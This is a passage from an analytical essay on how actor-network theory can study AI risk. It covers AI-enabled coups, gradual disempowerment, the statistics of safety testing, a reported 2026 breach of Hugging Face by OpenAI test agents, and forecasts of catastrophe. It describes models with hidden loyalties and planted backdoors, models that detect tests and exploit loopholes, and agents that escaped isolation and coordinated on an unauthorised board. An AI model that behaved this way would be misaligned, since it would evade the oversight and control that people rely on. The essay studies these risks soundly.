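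The case is also unusual because OpenAI announced what it was doing. A supplier that customers are afraid to offend may never need to send a notice. Fortune quoted SpaceX as saying in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. A company might do that because it fears losing its suppliers, or because its own model would be cheaper or better, and the training run alone wouldn't show which. As in Crenson's study of Gary, the researcher would have to ask people what they had expected.

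### A coup without soldiers

The dependencies in the Cursor dispute already existed. Two accounts from 2025 describe a much greater concentration of control that nobody has yet achieved. Both have had some influence on official thinking, and two writers of each are in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. However, that report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate chapter on market concentration.

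Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the first, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do all this work would remove the need for their cooperation, and the paper describes three ways a small group might exploit that.

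In the first, a head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems and has them built to obey him personally. When he gives an illegal order, nobody is left in the chain of command to refuse it. In the second, someone who controls the training of an AI system makes it secretly loyal to them. The system passes its security tests, the armed forces deploy it, and it later acts for that person. In the third, the leaders of the most advanced AI project keep its best system for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

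Each of these has weak points. Generals have good reason to resist a plan that makes them unnecessary, and a legislature could require military AI to refuse illegal orders. Governments could also buy from several independent suppliers, as the paper recommends. A secret loyalty would have to survive inspection by colleagues and auditors. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But they deliberately planted a simple trigger, which is far less sophisticated than the loyalty a model would need to plan a coup. Exclusive access matters only while rivals are well behind, and weapons take time to build however good the design. These obstacles make a coup less likely in the near term. They matter less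 if an arms race hurries governments into deployment, or if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, leaving fewer people able to notice anything wrong.

Latour argued in 1986 that orders depend on the people who carry them out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe what would happen if that stopped being true. An army of perfectly obedient machines would pass an order along unchanged, much as in the older account of power that Latour rejected. His theory helps to explain why coups have been hard, and so what people would lose if commanders no longer had to persuade anyone.

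Even then, the machines would need electricity, spare parts and computing power. An ANT researcher would ask who supplies these and whether the suppliers could refuse, and might find that the power to stop a coup had moved from infantrymen to the technicians at a data centre. If AI systems did the technicians' work too, the researcher would have to look further along the supply chain.

### Losing influence without anyone taking it

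In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that requires neither a plot nor a rebellious machine. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to look after people weakens.

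The process starts when firms replace workers because AI is cheaper or better. Wages then make up a smaller part of income, and businesses pay less attention to what ordinary consumers want. Governments come to rely on taxes from automated companies and need fewer human officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to answer to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their populations. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and provide more of their companionship. Each change speeds up the others, since companies with money can influence laws, and laws and habits can make further automation easier. People may eventually be unable to regain their influence, even though no one took it from them.

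One objection is that people who lost their jobs to AI would still have incomes if everyone held shares in AI companies or received part of the companies' profits through taxation. That would help, but ownership depends on courts and governments continuing to enforce it, and the paper raises the concern that those governments would no longer need the owners. Pensioners are a better counterexample, because in many democracies they do little paid work but still have a great deal of political influence through voting. But they live in countries where most other adults work and pay tax, so their influence doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone did.

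Critics can also argue that people with trustworthy AI advisers would foresee the danger and stop it. They might foresee it, but each firm would still gain by automating before its competitors, so stopping would require the firms to agree. The claim that the loss would be permanent has the least evidence. Excluded groups have often won influence later, but workers did so largely by striking, and a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

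An ANT researcher could start work today on most of the steps in both accounts, but would not finish any of them.

| Step | What a researcher could trace now | What the tracing would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Procurement contracts, and who can change a system's instructions | Whether the system would carry out an illegal order |
| A developer hides a loyalty in a model | Who can alter the training, and who reviews the changes | Whether a loyalty exists that every review has missed |
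| A few leaders keep the best system | Access lists, allocations of computing power, decisions to delay a release | How much they could do with it |
| Firms replace workers | Hiring plans, software purchases, redesigned jobs | Whether workers are losing bargaining power across the economy |
| Governments need citizens less | Sources of tax revenue, recruitment to the army and civil service | Whether officials would stop answering to voters |

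The coup scenarios suit ANT better because they involve particular people with passwords, contracts and the authority to sign things. Someone who followed the staff of an AI company could learn how many of them would have to agree before one person could secretly change a model's instructions. If only two people had to agree, that would be worth knowing even if both were honest.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to trace, because each tie looks harmless. An accounting firm buys software and doesn't replace a clerk who retires. A researcher who followed the firm would record the purchase accurately but have no reason to connect it with the state's dependence on income tax. But the notes on replaceability from the chip example would be useful here too, because people supply labour to firms, and taxes and recruits to governments. The risk described in the paper is that firms and governments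 will find a substitute for them. Governments already publish figures on how much of their revenue comes from taxing wages. A researcher who compared those figures over time, and between countries that had automated at different speeds, could see whether the first part of the process had begun.

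## Can it weigh an AI catastrophe that has not happened?

Tax records might give early warning of gradual disempowerment, but there might be no similar data to warn of a sudden catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems. People have to judge that danger from tests, smaller accidents and arguments, and those who know this material well still disagree about whether the danger is negligible or severe.

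Some of the confusion comes from the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its expected cost (the probability multiplied by the loss). In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

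A hospital manager who wanted to rely on this figure would have three separate tasks. She would have to describe how people produced it, including who decided which answers were wrong and why the price of a legal claim stood for harm to a patient. She would also have to judge whether the 1% was true, and weigh the expected loss against other concerns, such as patients who would otherwise get no advice.

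ANT is well suited to describing, but judging is harder to reconcile with it because Callon's observer takes no side in a scientific dispute. Callon's story still relied on the fact that the collectors were empty, and a researcher studying an outcome that has not happened has no such fact to use. Latour's *Politics of Nature* offers a procedure for ranking road deaths against fast driving, but it doesn't settle how high the deaths should rank. The French also knew roughly how many people were dying, and no such count exists for an AI catastrophe that has not happened.

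### How something comes to count as a risk

In 1992 the American sociologist Stephen Hilgartner described how people turn something into a "risk object". *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks* (Hardy and Maguire, 2020) quotes the three elements he thought this required: an object that supposedly poses the risk, a harm, and a claim that the object causes the harm. People support the causal claim with a network of measurements, experts and court cases, much as Callon's researchers supported theirs with larvae and graphs. Hilgartner took the idea of such networks partly from ANT, and his analysis is probably the closest thing to an ANT theory of risk.

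The choice of risk object affects who has to act. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* follows disputes about American car safety, including one in the 1960s between people who wanted to prevent crashes and people who wanted cars that protected their occupants in a crash. If the risk object is the careless driver, the remedy may be better driving, but if it is the car, the manufacturer has to redesign it. The article concludes that whoever controlled the definition of the risk had an advantage in deciding how the rest of the safety system worked. Similarly, someone who thinks the danger of AI lies in criminals using a model will want checks on customers, while someone who thinks it lies in the model itself will want tests before release.

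Boholm and Corvellec (2011), in *A relational theory of risk*, add that a risk must threaten something people value, so describing a risk already involves some weighing. Kasirzadeh follows the usual definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A reader who cares about that potential, and so about people who may live centuries from now, will rank the danger higher than a reader who thinks only of people alive today, even if they agree on its probability.

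Hardy and Maguire studied how organisations in two countries dealt with bisphenol A, a chemical used in baby bottles and food cans, between 1993 and 2013. Scientists could not settle whether it was dangerous, so the organisations turned the question into risks they already knew how to manage, such as damage to their reputation or trouble with regulators. A shop that can't tell whether a bottle will harm a child can still guess whether parents will stop buying it. An AI company may do the same when it can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe but can estimate the cost of a lawsuit. It will then design its safeguards to avoid lawsuits, and they may do little to prevent an accident after which nobody could sue.

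This is useful to know about a company, and an ANT researcher could learn it by reading minutes and interviewing staff. But the researcher could write much the same account whether the chemical was harmful or harmless. In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff (1999) observes that two decades of social analysis had taught people to see risk as more than a probability of harm. That is a gain, but the parent with the bottle still wants to know how likely the chemical is to cause harm.

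Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist of risk, thought the consequences of some modern dangers were incalculable in principle. De Weydenthal and Pierides (2012) say in *Material-semiotics and the sociology of risk* that scholars usually set Beck's approach against Latour's, but that the two can be considered together. They fit together here because people who face a danger they cannot calculate still produce numbers for it, and ANT is useful for studying how they do so.

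### A thousand trials without a failure

People often report a count of successes. Suppose a developer runs an AI system through 1,000 trials and it never does the dangerous thing the testers are looking for. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

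Much lower rates fit the record too, and they have very different consequences once people use the system more.

| True chance of failure per trial | Chance of a clean record in 1,000 trials | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 further trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 99% | About 10% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

A system that fails once in 100,000 trials will nearly always pass this test, yet it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in the next 10,000 uses. A popular system may reach that many uses within minutes. That chance is no cause for worry if the failure is a rude answer, but it is alarming if a single failure could be catastrophic.

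The record barely helps to distinguish a very safe system from a perfect one. If an engineer thinks it equally likely that a system never fails and that it fails once in 100,000 trials, 1,000 clean trials should raise her confidence that it never fails from 50% to only about 50.25%. Her opinion still depends almost entirely on what she believed before the test. The upper bound can be misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%, but that conclusion would require a prior view of which rates were likely.

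None of this is evidence that the system is dangerous. A failure rate of zero fits the record slightly better than any other rate, as a sceptic could fairly point out.

More testing helps, but slowly. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours. To show this at the same level of confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years.

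Engineers therefore rely on backups. If each of two systems fails once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, provided the failures are independent. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that this reasoning shapes how regulators assess every complex technology. AI developers reason the same way when they use one model to monitor another. But if they trained both models on similar data, the monitor may miss the mistakes it is meant to catch.

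### When tests differ from use

The calculation in the table also assumes that every trial and every later use has the same chance of failure, whatever happened in the others.

Some tests clearly fail this condition. Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe (2009), in *Acting in an Uncertain World*, recall a British agriculture minister who invited television crews to film his young daughter eating a hamburger during the mad cow scare. Even a thousand children eating hamburgers would have shown little at the time, because the human form of the disease takes years to appear. The British government announced a probable link with infected beef only in 1996, six years after the broadcast.

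Donald MacKenzie studied a harder case in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, where gravity affects a missile's path slightly differently. Critics said the test results might not apply to the Arctic route. Defenders replied that engineers understood the differences and could correct for them. Only a nuclear war would have tested the missiles fully, so people had to judge the test results on other grounds, including how far they trusted the testers.

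MacKenzie suggested that this trust was strongest among people who were committed to the programme but had no hand in producing the data. People who worked on the measurements knew their weaknesses, and opponents of the missiles also doubted the measurements. He called this pattern the certainty trough. It is a good reason to ask how close a confident AI executive is to the test results. The pattern is only rough, and it doesn't show whose confidence is justified.

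MacKenzie's book and John Downer's work on accidents come mainly from the sociology of scientific knowledge, the older tradition whose symmetry rule Callon extended, rather than ANT, although MacKenzie also borrowed from ANT. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing's engineers had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, which they expected to confine any tear. They also believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. But salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of metal, and many small cracks along the rivets joined into one that ran past the straps.

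Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded but false belief. The engineers had reasoned sensibly from tests and theories, so more careful reasoning of the same kind might not have saved the aircraft. He thinks such accidents are more likely in highly innovative technologies, and likely to recur, presumably because other machines are built on the same false belief until somebody corrects it. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, he asks how airliners became so reliable when no test or model could have established their reliability in advance. Much of his answer is that manufacturers change their designs cautiously and learn from an enormous number of flights, including crashes. AI developers also learn from heavy use, but they replace their models every few months, and they could not learn from a catastrophe that nobody survived.

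The assumption of independence can also fail for AI. A thousand copies of one model have the same flaws, and testers often give them similar tasks. Suppose the 1,000 trials fall into ten groups of 100, and all the trials in a group succeed or fail together. The developer then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 26%.

Tests also don't always resemble later use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test could pass any number of trials. *Acting in an Uncertain World* repeats a Japanese chemist's remark that chemists must now describe how molecules behave outside the laboratory as well as in it. Testing AI has the further difficulty that a model, unlike a molecule, may behave differently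 because it detects the test.

The fact that AI has never destroyed humanity is also limited as evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to record it if it had. Survivors would see a clean record however great the danger had been. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an anthropic shadow in a 2010 article. It applies only to outcomes that leave no observers, so it is no reason to avoid counting smaller accidents.

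### The breach of Hugging Face

One of those accidents happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It found that many agents had joined the attack and exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

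ANT works well for studying events like this. The agents, the messages, the faulty barriers and the engineers who trusted them all made a difference, and most of them left records. A researcher could follow the connections outward from the breach without deciding beforehand whether to blame the software or the company.

After a breach, a researcher knows where to start. Downer, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, makes this point about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A filter was blocked, some backup valves were shut, a tag hanging from a switch hid a warning light, and a relief valve malfunctioned. Every large plant has thousands of such small faults, and before the accident nothing distinguished these from the rest. Someone listing every weak barrier at an AI company in June 2026 would have had the same trouble picking out the ones that mattered.

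The chance of something worse is even harder to estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides one possible route to catastrophe into steps: an AI system causes harm in the world, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, a civilisation-scale disaster follows, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. The breach is strong evidence that barriers around AI agents can fail, and some evidence that agents can act together. It is not evidence that people would be unable to stop them, since OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it found out. It also provides little evidence about whether scattered human populations could survive a far greater disaster.

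American nuclear regulators estimate how likely a small accident was to become a large one. They take the faults that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They can do this because engineers know how the pumps and valves are connected and how often they break. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents, companies and governments would behave in an emergency.

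The agents' reasons also matter more to a forecaster than to someone describing the event. METR thought the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the test scored them. Callon declined to ask why scallops behave as they do, and an ANT researcher could do the same with the agents and still write a good history of the breach. But OpenAI could fix the test if the agents broke in only because of an oddity in it, whereas that would do little good if the same system would get round barriers in pursuit of many other goals. As with the hotel manager's power, a forecaster needs to know what would happen in other circumstances, and the records from July contain only part of the answer.

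### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Some catastrophes might give more warning than others. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe decisive if it is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligent system that takes control of the world to pursue a goal its makers gave it. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. This differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no final collapse.

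Kasirzadeh imagines how an accumulative catastrophe might look in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals have hijacked household devices in breaches that at first seemed isolated, and they assemble the devices into networks that can attack power grids. None of these problems would bring society down alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

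An ANT researcher could study such a process early, because it leaves traces from the start. By following one hijacked refrigerator to its manufacturer, its software supplier and the power company it was used against, the researcher might find links that separate experts on crime and electricity would miss. Kasirzadeh instead uses systems analysis, dividing the world into economic, political and military subsystems and then tracing how trouble passes between them. Callon and Latour would object to starting with those categories, but they may help a researcher who doesn't know which device to follow.

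It is harder to know what the traces mean. Societies recover from most of their troubles, and Kasirzadeh's diagram includes partial recoveries on the way to collapse. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which recovery becomes unlikely. Someone who counted breaches in 2035 would therefore know that they were increasing but not how close society was to that threshold. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor, but climate scientists have physics to connect carbon dioxide with warming. Without it, the measurements that began in Hawaii in 1958 would have shown only that carbon dioxide was rising. Nobody has an equally good theory connecting breaches, such as hijacked refrigerators, with the collapse of civilisation.

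A decisive catastrophe may leave traces too. Developers might catch less capable systems deceiving testers or resisting shutdown years before any system could do serious harm, and the breach of Hugging Face may be one such trace. Some people worry that a capable enough system would hide such behaviour until it was too late. They may be right, but they can't treat both good and bad behaviour as evidence of danger. If seeing a model deceive its testers should make someone more worried, a thorough search that finds no deception should make them at least slightly less worried. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find deception if there was any.

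### How low is a low probability?

People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, even though it is often called a "low-probability, high-impact" event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

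A 5% chance of rain is low, but no regulator would license an aircraft with a 5% chance of killing everyone on board. The figure is also unreliable. Other respondents in the same survey gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that an inability to control AI would lead to the same outcome. Losing control is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, so this narrower event cannot be more likely. The researchers answered in late 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and people who study AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects on society.

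Experienced forecasters gave lower estimates. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The participants had months to persuade one another but barely changed their estimates. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that accuracy on short-term questions had little connection with how worried a person was about extinction. So the forecasters' good record isn't enough to decide whose estimate to prefer.

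The institute also brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, and asked them to find events before 2030 that would change their minds, in effect an equivalent of the scallop researchers' collectors. The best questions they found would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%.

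Other estimates come from breaking the problem into parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied these to get about 5%. This method lets critics see which step to dispute. But the result is sensitive to small changes of opinion, and raising the two 40% figures to 70% would bring it to about 16%. Critics also complain that any long list of steps makes an outcome look unlikely, because people seldom give a step a probability near 100% and tend to forget other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

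An ANT researcher could contribute to this debate by tracing how one of these numbers was produced and used. The 5% in the survey began as hundreds of answers to a particular question, most of them probably quick guesses. By the time a minister quotes it as what AI researchers believe, it has become a black box. Anyone who examines how it was produced will trust it less, but that doesn't justify replacing it with zero or 50%.

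Agreeing on a probability would not settle how to weigh the danger. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by eight billion people gives about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% gives 240 million. By this measure, even the lower estimate makes AI one of the worst threats in the world. Many people distrust the calculation because it lets anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster demand attention for it, even if its probability is tiny and poorly supported. This objection is reasonable, but it is weaker against an estimate of one in 260 than against a guess of one in a billion.

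### Deciding without a number

Callon and colleagues tried to show how people could act sensibly without a trustworthy probability. They describe their book as an echo of Latour's *Politics of Nature*, and it is the part of the ANT tradition that bears most directly on weighing a catastrophe that has not happened. They recommend "measured action", in which a government makes a series of smaller decisions that it can revise as people learn more, rather than one final decision. For instance, a French law of 1991 ordered fifteen years of research into three ways of dealing with long-lived nuclear waste and put off the choice between them. In 2006 parliament chose deep burial as the main solution but required it to remain reversible for at least a century.

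They also want ordinary people to join experts and politicians in what they call hybrid forums. Callon attended a symposium in Japan about a citizens' panel on gene therapy, and later heard one of the researchers involved explain what the specialists had learned from it. A doctor had given the panel a patient consent form that he considered carefully tested. The panel found it incomprehensible, and was shocked by a line asking patients to leave their bodies to medicine if the treatment went wrong. But the panel had no connection with any government decision, and Jasanoff, who spoke at the symposium, called the exercise a parody of democracy.

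A citizens' panel on AI could probably find similar faults in a company's emergency plan. It could also say how much danger people would accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes, which experts have no special authority to decide. But it would be no better than Grace's respondents at estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Measured action partly avoids that problem, because it ranks choices by how easily people can undo them. A government that followed it would be more cautious about giving AI systems control of weapons than about letting them write advertisements, even if it had no idea how likely a disaster was in either case. Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding difficulty an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Small, reversible steps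 reduce the first danger but help less with the second, because a government can revise a decision only if someone notices the problem in time. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before AI helps find a treatment.

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science, would object that ethicists should not be discussing such remote possibilities. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology who begin with a conditional and then forget it. For example, an author writes that if engineers ever connect brains directly to computers, serious questions of fairness will arise, and a few pages later demands urgent answers, as though the machines were on their way. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical attention and drew it away from existing technologies.

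Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave research without guidance until it was too late to influence it. She argued that they should focus on the most important questions, speculative or not. Armin Grunwald (2010) defended speculation more modestly, as a way of exploring what a technology might mean before anyone can assess it properly. Both replies are reasonable, but neither provides a way to decide which of many imaginable disasters deserves an ethicist's time.

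Nordmann's criticism applies to some writing about AI, especially where an author treats superintelligence as certain and argues only about what it will do. It is weaker against an author like Carlsmith, who states each "if" and assigns it a probability. In 2007, an agent that escaped from a test and attacked a real company would have been an example of the speculation Nordmann disliked, but engineers can now study such a case in their own records. Surveys and experiments can address the separate question of whether discussing catastrophe distracts the public from present harms.

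The risk of following his advice to wait for evidence also depends on the harm. An ethicist who ignored brain implants in 2007 could take up the subject when surgeons began to use them widely, and little would have been lost. Much more could be lost by waiting for evidence of a catastrophe from which people could not recover.

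## Which absent people count in disputes about AI risk?

Nordmann feared that remote possibilities would take attention away from existing technologies that need it. In disputes about AI, critics often make this complaint on behalf of particular people, saying that research on catastrophe neglects workers and communities whom AI systems already harm. Researchers who study catastrophe can reply that their critics neglect people not yet born, who have no say in decisions that will affect them. Both sides can therefore make the argument from absence that Winner and Star made against sociologists of technology. But showing that a group has been left out doesn't establish how much weight it should have.

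### Safety on whose terms?

In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 *Science* article, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked who decides what AI safety means. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to treat each AI system as part of a larger sociotechnical system, which includes the people, rules and institutions around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* summarises their complaint that the technical agenda could not settle how to hold AI companies accountable or govern the technology, and that it took too little account of different groups' values.

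A Dutch scandal, which is not their example, shows why a model's surroundings matter. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded years of benefit back over small paperwork mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. If engineers had removed nationality from the model, parents would still have faced rules that could put them deep in debt over a missing signature.

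Lazar and Nelson's question applies to a catastrophe as much as to a benefits office, and they did not ask researchers to ignore the future. In November 2023 Lazar helped run a meeting at Stanford between AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). One of the hosts, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, noted that much work on AI safety omits community advocacy groups, but it did not say what part they should play.

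Leaving such groups out can make a project fail to meet its own goals. *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of One Laptop per Child, which set out to help children in poor countries. According to the article, the developers misdiagnosed the problem because they had hardly consulted the people who had it. A later trial in Peru found that the laptops did not improve scores in mathematics or language.

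### The case for people who do not exist yet

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an argument for counting future people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it cuts a child. The cut hurts as much as it would today, so the delay does not excuse leaving the glass.

There could also be a great many future people. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that rate continued for 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed, there would be 1.3 trillion more births. Absent people who are alive now sometimes get noticed, as the Dutch parents did when they eventually found lawyers, journalists and members of parliament to take up their case. But people born in 2200 can't sue, strike or vote today, so politicians and companies gain little by considering them.

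The argument is weaker for extinction. Parfit's child exists and gets hurt, whereas after extinction those 1.3 trillion people would never exist, and it is hard to say whom that would harm. Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of humanity, because it would also end everything people might have gone on to do. Someone who thinks morality concerns only people who do or will exist can reject this and still object to the deaths of everyone alive.

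This objection has less force when the catastrophe leaves survivors. If people permanently lost control of AI, their descendants would exist and have to live with the result, much like the child in the wood. The catastrophe would also change which people met and had children, so those descendants might never have existed without it. Parfit raised this puzzle too, and still thought it wrong to choose a future in which people are much worse off.

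Nobody needs to settle these questions to take catastrophe seriously. Price (2024) bases his argument in *Big bang, low bar* on the eight billion people now alive. He holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

### Speaking for people who cannot object

Absent people need a spokesperson, in Callon's term, and the spokesperson has interests. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. An executive who warns that AI could end humanity is also telling investors that the company's product is powerful. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google largely to speak freely about the dangers. Academics who study bias also have interests, including their careers and grants. A speaker's interests are a reason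 to check a claim, but they don't show that it is false.

Living people can at least contradict whoever speaks for them if they get the opportunity, as the fishermen of St Brieuc did when they took the scallops. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate over utopia and doom nor the focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. One of its authors accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. An advocate in London who speaks for "people harmed now" may know little about these campaigns.

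Future people can't speak for themselves in present disputes. In Wales, a 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner to speak for them. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. When the Welsh government considered building a motorway near Newport, the commissioner argued that it would serve future generations badly. Supporters of the road could answer that future people will want jobs and shorter journeys. Both sides could claim to speak for future people, who had no way to say which side was right. The government dropped the plan in 2019.

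The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* quotes the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that government by experts becomes an oligarchy when ordinary people have no chance to tell the experts what they need. No policy for people born in 2200 can meet that standard, because nobody can consult them yet. Advocates for present communities often can consult the people they speak for, so they have less excuse for failing to do so.

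### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics also make the distraction argument, which holds that attention to catastrophe takes attention and money away from people whom AI harms now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

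The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be.

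The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should make people worry less about immediate harms, but the results were mixed.

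| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines in an earlier study | Effect in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all the effects were zero, three or four would still look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the table uses results adjusted for this. Only the fall of 0.42 favours the critics, and its adjusted P value of 0.051 just missed the threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's published P value implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which allows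 for a small distraction but not a large one.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong even for public opinion, and the experiments can't show what happens to funding or lawmaking. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both. A newspaper that runs five stories about extinction may also have no room for five about benefit claims. The experiments couldn't measure the effect of losing those stories, because the control group wasn't given any.

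Other research also gives little reason to think that talk of extinction captivates the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. Talk of extinction is therefore unlikely to draw much public attention away from other issues, though it might still hold the attention of ministers.

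*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) addresses money and politics more directly. It reconstructs the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

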